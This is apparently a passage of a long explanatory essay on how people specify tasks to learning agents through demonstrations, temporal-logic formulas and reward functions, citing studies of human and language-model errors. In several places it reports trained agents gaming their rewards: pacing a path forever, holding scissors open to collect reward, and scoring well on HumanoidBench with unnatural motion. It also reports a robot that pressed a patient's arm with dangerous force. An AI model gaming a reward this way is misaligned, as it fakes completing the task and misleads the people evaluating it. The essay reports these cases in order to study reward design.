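*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a simple definition of learning from examples, restated here for tasks. A learner sees acceptable runs one at a time, in any order, with every acceptable run appearing at least once. After each run, it guesses the rule that determines which runs are acceptable. It has learned the rule if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. A class of rules is *learnable* if a single learner can learn every rule in the class, whatever the order of the examples.

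Gold's theorem rules this out for any class that contains an endless series of ever more permissive rules, together with a rule that allows everything that any of them allows. Water rules can form such a class. Suppose the agent can climb out of the water again. The rules are then

- never enter the water,
- enter it at most once,
- enter it at most twice, and so on without end, and
- enter it as often as you like.

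A teacher can defeat a learner by showing it runs with no entries until it guesses "never", then adding runs with one entry until it guesses "at most once", then runs with two, and so on. If the learner keeps updating its guess this way, it never settles on "as often as you like", although that is the rule that fits the whole sequence. If it does jump to "as often as you like" after seeing runs with at most, say, seven entries, the true rule could be "at most seven", and no later example would correct it.

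Finite-trace LTL can express every rule in this list, so even for this restricted logic, no learner can learn every rule from good examples alone.

Johnson wrote partly to correct misreadings of the theorem, including two about its scope. The theorem is about classes of rules, so it doesn't make the single rule "never enter the water" unlearnable. A learner that always guesses the strictest rule consistent with the examples gets that rule right immediately, but the same caution makes it fail on "as often as you like". The theorem also applies to every learner, not only to those without preconceptions. Strong biases can only change which rules a learner gets wrong.

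Labelled failures remove the obstacle because the learner can guess that any number of entries is allowed until it sees a failed run with too many, and then guess the strictest limit that fits the acceptable runs. Ordinary demonstrations don't include such failures.

### What a detour gives away

Gold's learner finds out only that a run is acceptable. But a demonstrator chose that run over others, and an efficient person takes a longer route only for a reason.

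Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, build a learner on this idea. In their example, an agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. Wind pushes it into water, and it visits a drying tile before going to recharge. The detour would waste time if the only task were to recharge safely, but it makes sense if the agent must dry off between getting wet and recharging.

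Their method looks for the rule with the highest value of

$$P(\text{runs}\mid\text{rule})\times P(\text{rule})$$

where the first factor is the probability that a demonstrator following the rule would produce the recorded runs, and the second is a prior that favours automata with short descriptions. In their experiments, the method efficiently identified a task from one or two demonstrations.

The same reasoning applies to the water rules. Suppose the learner first gives "as often as you like" a probability of 50%, "never" 25%, "at most once" 12.5%, and so on, halving each time. On the first map, the shortest route crosses one pond and the dry route takes four extra steps. As in the earlier reward example, each extra step makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. A player allowed to cross the pond takes the dry route 1.8% of the time, while a player who must never enter the water always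 takes it.

The player takes the dry route. The probability of "never" becomes

$$\frac{0.25\times 1}{0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.018}\approx 0.95$$

and a second dry run raises it to 99.9%. If the two routes had been equally long, the first dry run would have raised it only to 40%.

Suppose instead that the map has six ponds along the shortest route and the player wades through all of them. This rules out every limit below six. The remaining limits had a combined prior of only 0.8%, so the probability of "as often as you like" rises to 98%.

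The learner has now identified two rules from a class that is unlearnable in Gold's sense. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the learner will still get other rules wrong. Its prior makes some rules easier to learn and others harder. For example, a player who may enter the water at most 40 times behaves just like one with no limit until a map has more than 40 ponds. Until then, the learner will be confident that there is no limit.

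The example also depends on knowing how efficient the player is. If players who don't mind water took the dry route a quarter of the time, perhaps because they were exploring, the first dry run would raise the probability of "never" to only 57%.

Some ambiguities remain however many demonstrations the learner sees. On a map where the water is blue and nothing else is, "never step on anything blue" and "never enter the water" predict the same behaviour. If the learner initially considers the water rule ten times as likely as the other, it will still do so after a thousand recordings on that map. To tell the rules apart, it needs recordings from a different map, such as one with a blue carpet.

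### What no detector reports

A formula can refer only to what the detectors report, which is very little. *RM-VLM* (2026) notes that there are far fewer possible combinations of propositions than states of the environment. The stick task has three propositions, so there are at most eight combinations, whereas a camera image of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, can take $2^{100}$ values, or about $10^{30}$.

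If the same propositions hold at every step of two runs, no formula can distinguish them. For example, a robot that lays wood gently on the workbench and one that slams it down at the same moment satisfy the specification equally well if no proposition records how the wood is put down. A more expressive logic doesn't help, because the difference is lost when the run is reduced to propositions, before the logic is applied.

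An engineer can add a detector for slamming, and STL can limit the robot's speed. But the robot may still scrape the wood along the bench, or hold it so that it splinters. Someone has to anticipate each of these problems and give it its own measurement and threshold. Hand-written rewards have the same problem. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Littman and others on how hard it is to choose a penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

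A recording of a good carpenter contains the grip, the angle and the speed, and the carpenter doesn't need to know which of them matter. Many people can do things that they couldn't describe well enough for someone else to copy. They can demonstrate such a skill just by using it, but someone would have to work out how it works before writing a specification.

Demonstrations can convey prohibitions that nobody thought to write down. If every player walks around a flower bed, a cloned policy will tend to do so too, even if nobody built a flower detector. An agent that follows only the formula about water will walk through the flowers if that is quicker.

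A recorded demonstration doesn't show which movements the task requires. A robot that copies a carpenter's grip may also copy pauses to think or movements that only protect a sore shoulder. The robot can copy only what the equipment records. If the carpenter judges by touch and the robot learns from video, the most important part of the skill may be missing.

A learned reward model suits tasks where people can recognise a good attempt but can't easily demonstrate one or write a reward for it. Subramani and colleagues mention a simulated agent that learned to do backflips this way. These models usually score one transition at a time, so they share the limits of Markov rewards. Such a model could favour a graceful step past each rock, but it couldn't require the agent to pass both rocks on the same side.

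## What does each demand of the person, and how often do people get it wrong?

A carpenter can demonstrate a skill without being able to describe it, but must be able to perform it with the robot's arms. Sketches, formulas and rewards don't require this dexterity, but they do require other kinds of knowledge. Every method leaves the person something to check.

| | The person must know | The person must make | The person must check |
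|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | How to do the task with the agent's own controls | Enough recordings, including some recoveries from mistakes | Whether the recordings cover the situations the agent will meet |
| Policy sketch | The steps and their order | One list per task, with a single meaning for each name | Whether the learned behaviour matches the names |
| Formula | The exact requirement, and the logic | The formula and its detectors | Whether it accepts the right runs and rejects the rest |
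| Hand-written reward | How much each outcome is worth compared with the others | A number for every outcome | Which behaviour earns the most |

### Recording demonstrations

A person usually demonstrates a task to a robot by operating it remotely, and the equipment for this *teleoperation* varies widely in price. In *GELLO*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2023) list a 3D mouse at about $150, a virtual-reality set at $300, and a second robot arm used as the controller at $30,000. Their own device, GELLO, is a half-size copy of the robot's arm that costs about $300. The robot's joints follow the copy as the person moves it.

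Wu and colleagues tested the three cheap devices on 12 volunteers with no professional training in teleoperation. After a six-minute introduction and five minutes of practice per device, the volunteers used two robot arms to hang up a hat, take a sleeping mask out of a case, hand over a banana, fold a towel and plug in a USB cable. They succeeded in 92% of attempts with GELLO, 72% with the virtual-reality controllers and 63% with the mice. Plugging in the USB cable was the hardest task, with success rates of 83%, 50% and 58% respectively. A mouse or a virtual-reality controller only sets where the robot's hand should go, so the person can't feel when an arm is nearing the limit of its joints. GELLO, the half-size copy of the arm, becomes harder to move near that limit.

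Successful demonstrations also take a long time to record. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) cites the GELLO work for the estimate that an unfamiliar device can make a lay person four to seven times slower at an everyday task. A chore that takes 30 seconds by hand would then take 2 to 3.5 minutes. Fifty good recordings, the number Lazzati and colleagues had for each of their simulated household tasks, would take 100 to 175 minutes at the controls instead of 25. At a success rate of 72%, the person would also make about 19 failed attempts. Large datasets take far more effort, and Wu and colleagues mention one that took a team of researchers 17 months.

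Published results may make demonstrations look easier than they are. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers often train their demonstrators extensively or use members of their own team. Lay people don't necessarily know which recordings will help the learner, or when the policy is good enough that they can stop teaching. In Zhu and colleagues' driving experiment, the agent taught by one participant covered less track than a policy that only steered left.

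Behaviour cloning also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose that in one recording out of ten, the player at (3,1) presses "up" by mistake, walks back and makes the stick. The cloned policy will make the same mistake roughly a tenth of the time. But that recording also includes the way back from (3,2), which the flawless recording never showed. A recording with a mistake can therefore be worth keeping if the player recovers and finishes the task.

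### Writing a sketch

The ten crafting sketches contain only 32 names between them, so someone who knows the recipes could write them very easily. It is much less clear how long a newcomer would need, or how often they would leave out a step or use one name for two behaviours, because Andreas and colleagues didn't measure this. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, participants wrote driving instructions averaging 55 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, which suggests that lay people can produce short guidance without much trouble. But they gave advice such as staying on the track, and an ordered list of steps can go wrong in other ways.

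Errors in a policy sketch are easier to notice than errors in a formula or reward function. Success is defined separately from the sketch, so if the sketch is bad, the agent tends to learn slowly or never earn its reward. An error in a formula or reward function changes the definition of success, so the agent can learn the wrong task while training appears to go perfectly.

### Reading and writing formulas

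In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic (LTL). The study came about after two computer scientists attended a talk on using temporal logic to plan robot movements. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the subject, noticed.

The study ran in four rounds over two years, with 90 students, then 57 students, then 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and finally 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The questions covered three skills: translating formulas into English, translating English into formulas, and deciding whether a given run satisfies a formula. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. Participants made the most errors when translating English into formulas, which is the skill a person needs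 to instruct an agent.

Some of the errors came from leaving out an "always" or an "eventually", or adding one by accident. "If the workbench is broken, use the toolshed" might become the first of these formulas when it should be the second:

$$\text{broken}\to\Diamond\,\text{toolshed}\qquad\qquad\Box(\text{broken}\to\Diamond\,\text{toolshed})$$

The first formula applies only to the first step. If the workbench breaks on step two, an agent that never goes near the toolshed still satisfies the formula.

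"Until" also caused trouble. In ordinary English, an agent that never touches the workbench or the wood has obeyed the instruction "no workbench until you have wood". But ¬workbench U wood counts that run as a failure, because U requires the wood to arrive eventually. Someone who wants only the prohibition has to write

$$(\neg\text{workbench}\;U\;\text{wood})\,\lor\,\Box\neg\text{workbench}$$

A person who can't write formulas might still hope to approve one written by somebody else. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 starting positions in a grid game of capture the flag, each with an STL specification for the blue team's plans. They had to choose one of three answers: the specification is valid, meaning that every plan that satisfies it would win; some plan that satisfies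 it would lose; or no plan can satisfy it.

On average, people judged 45% of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that allowed blue to lose. Approving a specification that allows blue to lose is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one.

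Rewriting the formula as indented English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference, and neither did the formula's length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat (its correlation with the score was 0.28), but people familiar with them also tended to be overconfident. Participants in general were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

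The test was hard because a person approving a specification has to think of every plan it allows, and software is far better at that kind of search. A program could have checked these cases because winning at capture the flag has its own formal definition. The owner of a real robot usually has only an intention to compare the formula with. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable by people, and found that none had tested this on anyone but their own authors.

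### Putting a number on every outcome

People can still make mistakes when they write plain if-then rules instead of logic. In the Berkeley talk, Littman described studies in which non-programmers wrote such rules. Most had difficulty distinguishing "the dog goes outside while it is raining" from "it starts raining while the dog is outside". A rule triggered only by the dog going out will not run if the dog is already outside when the rain starts.

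Mistakes with rewards are subtler. In another study that Littman described, people taught a virtual dog to walk to a door without stepping on the flowers. Most gave it a positive reward for walking on the path, a negative one for stepping on the flowers and a positive one for reaching the door. But the best policy under these rewards is to walk up and down the path forever.

Suppose each step on the path earns 1, and the door earns 5 and ends the run. With a discount of 0.9, pacing forever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, so even a dog standing next to the door earns more by turning round. Going in is the better choice only if the door is worth more than 10, or more than 100 with a discount of 0.99. A better design gives a small penalty for each step on the path, a large one for the flowers and a reward for the door. Pacing then earns a negative total at any discount.

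Experts make the same kind of mistake. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. Besides the outcomes that matter, 13 clearly rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Rewarding such habits can change which policy is best unless it is done through potential-based shaping. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over for an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error.

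Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function, and most of the published ones they examined failed the first three. The first looks for unsafe bonuses of this kind. The second asks whether the reward function agrees with people about which of two drives is better. The third asks how much risk it tolerates, and a simple example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, shows how easily that goes wrong. A safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten then averages

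$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 50=4$$

so this reward function ranks it above a car that stays parked. Driving remains the better choice until the chance of a crash reaches one in six. To make the car stay parked whenever that chance exceeds one in a million, the designer would have to set the crash at about −10 million, which few people would guess.

A reward is hard to get right even when it depends on only a few numbers. Muslimani and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Serena Booth and others in which reinforcement-learning practitioners struggled to design a good reward for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with only four weights to set. People usually design a reward by training an agent, watching it, adjusting the reward and trying again. This is slow, and it can fit the reward to one learning algorithm or one version of the environment, so that the reward fails with another.

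The 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues offers a way to test a reward function before training anything. A person compares pairs of runs, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how far the reward function agrees:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y$ is the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

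The driving example compares four kinds of behaviour: driving safely, staying parked, crashing one time in ten, and always crashing. These make six pairs. A cautious person would rank staying parked above crashing one time in ten and agree with the reward function on the other five pairs, so $\sigma=(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. A weakness of this measure is that it gives every disagreement the same weight, including this one, where the reward function ranks higher the behaviour that gets people hurt.

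The coefficient seems to help. When 11 practitioners chose between pairs of finished reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, seeing the coefficient raised their rate of picking one that trained a good policy by 41%. A year later, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the more realistic task of matching another person's preferences by setting all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft between two flags.

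Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time if the designer had seen only the total reward of each run. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The low scores are striking because every designer had a master's degree or a doctorate and worked with reinforcement learning. The job was also laborious, as designers made an average of 44 adjustments each with the coefficient and 50 without it.

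### Letting a language model write it

Many of these errors happen when people turn an intention into notation, which language models can now do for them. Schön, Banse and colleagues report in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) that systems that use the most powerful language models to translate natural language into formulas have outperformed earlier methods on shared benchmarks.

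Such models are too large to run on most robots, so Schön and colleagues built a small translator that only answers multiple-choice questions. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", it answers whether there is a place to visit and which one, and the same for a place to avoid. A fixed program then assembles the answers into ◇street_5 ∧ □¬parking_lot_2. On a benchmark of instructions for a mine rover, their method made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model that could run locally. It always produces a valid formula, but the multiple-choice version can produce only formulas that its questions cover, so they built a second version that assembles nested formulas level by level.

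A valid formula can still have the wrong meaning. In the tests reported in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a specialised translator produced valid formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its outputs were equivalent to the intended formula. Automatic checks caught few of the errors. Of all outputs, 86.2% were valid, possible to satisfy and not trivial, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed these checks had the wrong meaning. The general language models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did worse, with only 7% to 15% of their outputs equivalent to the intended formula. These models date from 2024, so little can be inferred from their scores about the best models of late 2026.

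The pattern of errors may hold for longer than the error rates. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) finds that several language models fail more often as the formula gets larger and its temporal operators are more deeply nested. The length of the English instruction has a less consistent effect. "Get wood, iron, grass and gold, in any order" is therefore probably a safer instruction than a shorter one with an "until" inside a "whenever". Grounding, which means connecting the words to conditions in a concrete world, adds another source of error. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports a severe drop in accuracy when translators also had to do this.

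Language models also write reward functions. Usually the model writes the code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and reports that their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. Results can be poor without these revisions. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), Yang, Tong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write rewards in one pass for a simulated robot hand, and the trained agents almost never succeeded on the harder tasks.

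Language models can also repeat the mistake with the dog on the path. In a task with scissors, a language model included a reward for the scissors being open. The agent held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward without doing the task.

Improving the score doesn't help if the score itself is flawed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a test on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for human-shaped robots. Of 67 trained policies, 9 (about 13%) earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two of the researchers rated videos of the behaviour and judged all 9 unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. The reward that these policies exploited came with the benchmark, and the researchers were using it to evaluate rewards written by language models.

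### Who checks the result?

Watching the trained agent is a good check when failure is easy to see. Two raters judged whether a robot had completed its task, and their judgements correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involve caring for a patient. One robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That is enough to cause severe pain, but force is hard to judge from a video.

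A language model that writes a formula can also explain it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) prompted models to match each phrase of a requirement to part of the formula, which gives a reader who doesn't know the symbols something to look at. But because the same model writes both, the explanation may match the requirement even where the formula does not. Plain English doesn't guarantee better checking either, since the people in Siu and colleagues' experiment did no better with formulas written out in words.

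Judging an example run is easier for a person than comparing formulas. Suppose two translations of the stick task are ◇(wood ∧ ◇workbench) and ◇wood ∧ ◇workbench. Most people would struggle to say how they differ. Software can compare the two automata and find a run that only one of them accepts, such as using the workbench first and fetching the wood afterwards. The person then only has to say whether that run should count as a success, which requires no knowledge of formal logic.

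*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* supplies runs that should pass and runs that should fail for each of its instructions, so a program can test a translation without a human auditor. Outside a benchmark, the robot's owner has to say which runs should pass, and somebody has to choose runs that expose the error. Both translations of the stick task above leave out the rule about water. Whenever they disagree about a run, the first formula rejects it and the second accepts it. The owner would reject it too, because the steps are in the wrong order. The owner's answers would therefore favor the first formula, even though it still lets the agent wade through the water.

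## When does telling beat showing in experiments?

Many people who can't write a correct formula can still explain a rule in ordinary language. Psychologists have compared such explanations with demonstrations, using online games in which one player knows which objects are valuable and has to teach another. Language did best when the rule was complicated and the teacher could see the features it depended on.

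### The same rule by chat and by demonstration

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which the learner had eight seconds to steer a figure around the screen and collect objects. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. A rule determined whether each kind was worth 1 point or −1, and only the teacher could see the points. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent the learner chat messages, while others played the round again as the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to say what each kind was worth.

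The rules had three levels of complexity. The simplest used one feature; for example, blue objects might be good and pink ones bad. The next combined two, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest used all three.

Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners taught by chat gave more correct answers than those taught by demonstration, and their lead grew with the complexity of the rule. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with chat for the simplest rule, 2.3 times for the middle level and 3.6 times for the hardest.

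Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a rule simpler than the true one, although the difference from chat was small. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, for example, a learner might conclude that triangles were good and everything else was bad. A preference for short rules helped Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' specification learner, but it misleads when the true rule is long.

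Chat teachers could name the features, while demonstrators could only pick up particular objects. To test whether this explained the difference, Sumers and colleagues ran a second experiment, which 284 pairs finished. Half the conditions hid the colours, shapes and fills from the teacher, who could still see where the good and bad objects were. Chat teachers in these conditions described locations instead, with messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". Their learners understood less, even though the teachers wrote more. Even with the simplest rule, these pairs scored fewer points over the whole game than pairs using demonstrations.

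Hiding the features hardly affected demonstrations. Three quarters of all replays earned the highest score possible in that round, and a teacher can play well without knowing what the objects look like to the learner. The learner then has to find the rule. With the two-feature rule, demonstrators rated the game as easy and their learners rated it as hard, whereas chat teachers and their learners agreed on how hard it was.

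### When a rough version of the rule is enough

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) describes an earlier game in which language had no such lead. Objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles had positive values, triangles were worth nothing and squares had negative values, and colour determined how large the value was. The table gives the average final scores of 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone.

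| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Playing alone, with the points visible | 168 |
| Demonstration, features hidden from the teacher | 105 |
| Chat, features visible to the teacher | 100 |
| Demonstration, features visible to the teacher | 98 |
| Chat, features hidden from the teacher | 59 |
| Playing alone, with only the features visible | 59 |

Learners did no better with chat from a teacher who couldn't see the features than with no teacher. When the teacher could see the features, chat and demonstration worked about equally well. A likely reason is that "collect circles" already earns many of the points, and a learner can pick that up by watching.

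The two groups still learned different things. Demonstration learners gave more weight to circles in general. Only chat learners with fully informed teachers valued the best combination, such as pink circles, as highly as they should have. Their teachers tended to mention this combination immediately, but some mentioned only late in the game, or never, that triangles were worthless. Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then correcting the details in words.

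### Two networks with no common language

People bring a shared vocabulary to these games, which could explain the whole advantage of language. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed that shared vocabulary by training pairs of neural networks from scratch. One network was given the value of every colour and shape. The other had to choose the best of three objects after receiving either two demonstrations of a good choice or a message of ten symbols whose meanings developed during training.

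With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better than language on value assignments unseen in training. There are only 3! × 3! = 36 assignments, and the networks that used language overfitted to the ones they were trained on. With four to six colours and shapes, language worked better. At six, there are 518,400 assignments and 7,140 possible sets of three objects to demonstrate with, so two demonstrations cover very little.

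Language also worked better than demonstration when the teacher had little training. When the teacher had seen only 5% of the possible assignments, the student taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while the student taught through language still did well above chance. In one such run, the language teacher used only two different messages, so each must have had a general meaning, such as which colours and shapes were good. The result suggests that language can have an advantage on harder tasks even without an inherited vocabulary. It doesn't show how large the advantage would be for people, because the networks' codes are unlike human languages.

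### What people do differently when they mean to teach

Demonstrators in the two Sumers studies mostly just played well. But people can also choose actions to inform an observer, as *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments with 60 people each.

In the first, players had to reach one of three goals on a grid. Half of them only had to reach it, and the other half also had to show a partner which goal was the right one. The players with a partner were more likely to take a route that ruled out the other goals early, although reaching the goal would have shown the partner which one it was anyway.

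In the second, players crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, and the player knew which. People who were only playing took an efficient route to the goal, while people who were showing visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth across them. On average, those who were showing returned to an already visited square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. These extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty.

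Ho and colleagues describe such a teacher with a formula:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid\tau)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\tau'}P(R\mid\tau')^{\alpha}}$$

$P(R\mid\tau)$ is the probability that an observer who expects ordinary play would assign to the true reward function $R$ after seeing the run $\tau$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the teacher prefer informative runs more strongly.

The stick map shows the effect. As before, a player who doesn't mind water takes the dry route half the time, while a player who minds it always does. Suppose an observer considers both kinds of player equally likely. After a dry run, the probability that the player minds water is

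$$\frac{1}{1+\frac12}=\frac23$$

A teacher who doesn't mind water wants the observer to find that out. The observer would give the truth a probability of 1/3 after a dry run and 1 after a wet run. With $\alpha=1$, this teacher therefore goes through the water three times in four. A dry run is now stronger evidence that the teacher minds water, because a teacher who didn't would probably have gone through it. A learner that knows it is being taught should raise the probability that the teacher minds water to $1/(1+\frac14)$, or 80%.

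### Should the learner assume that it is being taught?

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. When the demonstrator is teaching, that assumption makes the learner too cautious: it ends up 67% confident when 80% would be justified. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the opposite mistake, assuming someone is teaching when they are only doing the task, is at least as bad in every game where both players want the same outcome.

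The proof takes three comparisons. Let $U$ be the shared payoff, with the person's behaviour first and the learner's assumption second:

$$U(\text{teach},\text{teach})\ge U(\text{teach},\text{do})\ge U(\text{do},\text{do})\ge U(\text{do},\text{teach})$$

The first and last steps hold because a learner with the right assumption does at least as well as one with the wrong assumption. The middle step holds because the teacher picks runs to help a learner that expects ordinary play, so that learner does at least as well with teaching as with ordinary play.

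For the water example, the table gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the learner ends up assigning to the truth.

| | Learner expects ordinary play | Learner expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 71% | 73% |
| Person is only playing | 62% | 60% |

Having a teacher helps the learner much more than recognising one, which helps only a little. The learner benefits even if it doesn't realise that the person is teaching.

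Real people don't follow the formula consistently. When Milli and Dragan reanalysed the coloured-tile data, the learner that expected ordinary play did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is probably because people vary in how much they adapt their behaviour for an observer. Letting the learner estimate how much each person adapts didn't help.

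For inverse reinforcement learning, the ordinary assumption is a reasonable default, and asking people to show the task instead of just doing it can still help. Ho and colleagues gave both sets of runs to a standard algorithm that made no allowance for teaching, and it inferred the rewards more accurately from the runs in which people were showing the task. They didn't test behaviour cloning, where asking people to show the task could backfire because the cloned policy would copy the detours and the walking back and forth.

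### How many examples is a sentence worth?

Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum, in *How many observations is one generic worth?*, compared telling with showing on a single scale. They introduced adults to invented categories, such as a bird called a "fep", and asked how likely the next fep was to have white wings. Some people had read the sentence "Feps have white wings". Others had seen one to four white-winged feps, which a scientist either presented deliberately or came across by accident.

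Among the 347 people in the main analysis, the sentence led to more confident predictions than one deliberate example. There was strong evidence that it was equivalent to three deliberate examples, and stronger evidence that it was equivalent to four. Even four accidental examples did not clearly match the sentence. The sentence plus one deliberate example had more effect than the sentence alone.

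The number of examples a sentence can replace must depend on what the sentence describes and how far the learner can trust it. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) calculated this number for an idealised learner in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*. They model a task as a list of unknown numbers $w$, such as the weights in a reward function. A demonstration is one random input $x$ and its output, $y=w\cdot x$ plus random noise with a variance of 1, which is much simpler than a recorded run. A description supplies a guess $m$ for the whole list.

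Three quantities determine what the description is worth:

- The **dimension** $d$ is how many numbers the task contains.
- The **specificity** $c$ is $1/\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the typical distance (the standard deviation) between each true number and the guess. If the guesses are usually within about 0.1, then $c=100$.
- The **reliability** $p$ is the probability that the description concerns the right task. If it concerns another task, $m$ has nothing to do with $w$.

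The description's value is the number of extra demonstrations that a learner without it would need to predict equally well.

When the description is reliable ($p=1$), a learner that has seen no demonstrations predicts $m\cdot x$. Each input coordinate has a variance of 1, so the squared errors in the $d$ numbers add up, and the expected squared error is $d\tau^2=d/c$.

A learner that has only demonstrations, and knew nothing beforehand, fits the numbers by least squares. After $t$ demonstrations, its expected squared error is $d/(t-d-1)$, a standard result for random inputs that holds when $t$ is greater than $d+1$. The description is worth the $t$ at which the two errors are equal:

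$$\frac{d}{c}=\frac{d}{t-d-1}\quad\text{so}\quad t=c+d+1$$

If every demonstration gave equally good information about all $d$ numbers, the second error would be $d/t$ and the description would be worth exactly $c$ demonstrations. Random inputs cover some combinations of the numbers less well than others, and making up for this takes $d+1$ more demonstrations.

With $d=5$ and $c=100$, the description leaves an error of 5/100 = 0.05. A learner without it needs 106 demonstrations to reach the same error, because 5/(106 − 6) is also 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues get 105.9 in their worked case, where the learner starts with some knowledge of the task, namely that each number has an average of 0 and a variance of 10.

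### Descriptions of the wrong task, or of part of the right one

Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the same description concerns the wrong task. The best prediction without demonstrations uses $0.9m$ instead of $m$, as a hedge. If the description is right, the hedge adds an error of about $0.1^2\times 10=0.1$ for each number. If it is wrong, the error is about $10+0.9^2\times 10=18.1$. The average is

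$$0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 18.1=1.9$$

for each number, or 9.5 for all five, compared with 0.05 for the reliable description. A learner without any description starts with an error of 50 and gets down to 9.5 after about 4.7 demonstrations, so that is all the description is worth at this point.

More detail helps this description very little. Raising $c$ from 1 to 100 increases its value only from 4.1 to 4.7 demonstrations, compared with an increase from 5.9 to 105.9 for a reliable description. When the learner knows very little beforehand, the limit is $p^2d$, which is 4.05 here.

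Demonstrations remove most of this limit because the learner can check the description against them. If the guesses fit the outputs well, the description is very probably about the right task and the learner can rely on its detail, but if they fit badly, the learner can largely ignore it. The description's value starts at 4.7 and hardly changes over the first few demonstrations, but it reaches 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after a hundred. The value of a description that is certainly about the right task but very vague, with $c$ around 0.52, also starts at 4.7 but falls to 0.45. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an instruction that may be wrong should come with demonstrations.

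| Description ($d=5$, $c=100$) | Worth before any demonstration | Worth after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Right task, all five numbers | 105.9 | 103 |
| One-in-ten chance of the wrong task | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Right task, only three of the five numbers | 3.2 | 44.0 |

The last row is a partial description, and its value rises for a different reason. It leaves two of the five numbers completely open, and each contributes an error of 10. Against that total of 20, knowing the other three numbers very precisely is almost no better than knowing them roughly, so about three demonstrations would do as well as the description. As demonstrations arrive, they narrow down the two open numbers, and the remaining error becomes small enough that precise knowledge of the other three matters. After very many demonstrations, the value approaches 60, which is the average over all five numbers when three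 have a specificity of about 100 and two have none.

### Language models against the ideal learner

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models make good use of descriptions. They gave six models a few numbers scattered around an unknown average and asked for the next one. The description was a sentence with a guess at the average and the standard deviation of that guess. The ideal prediction is

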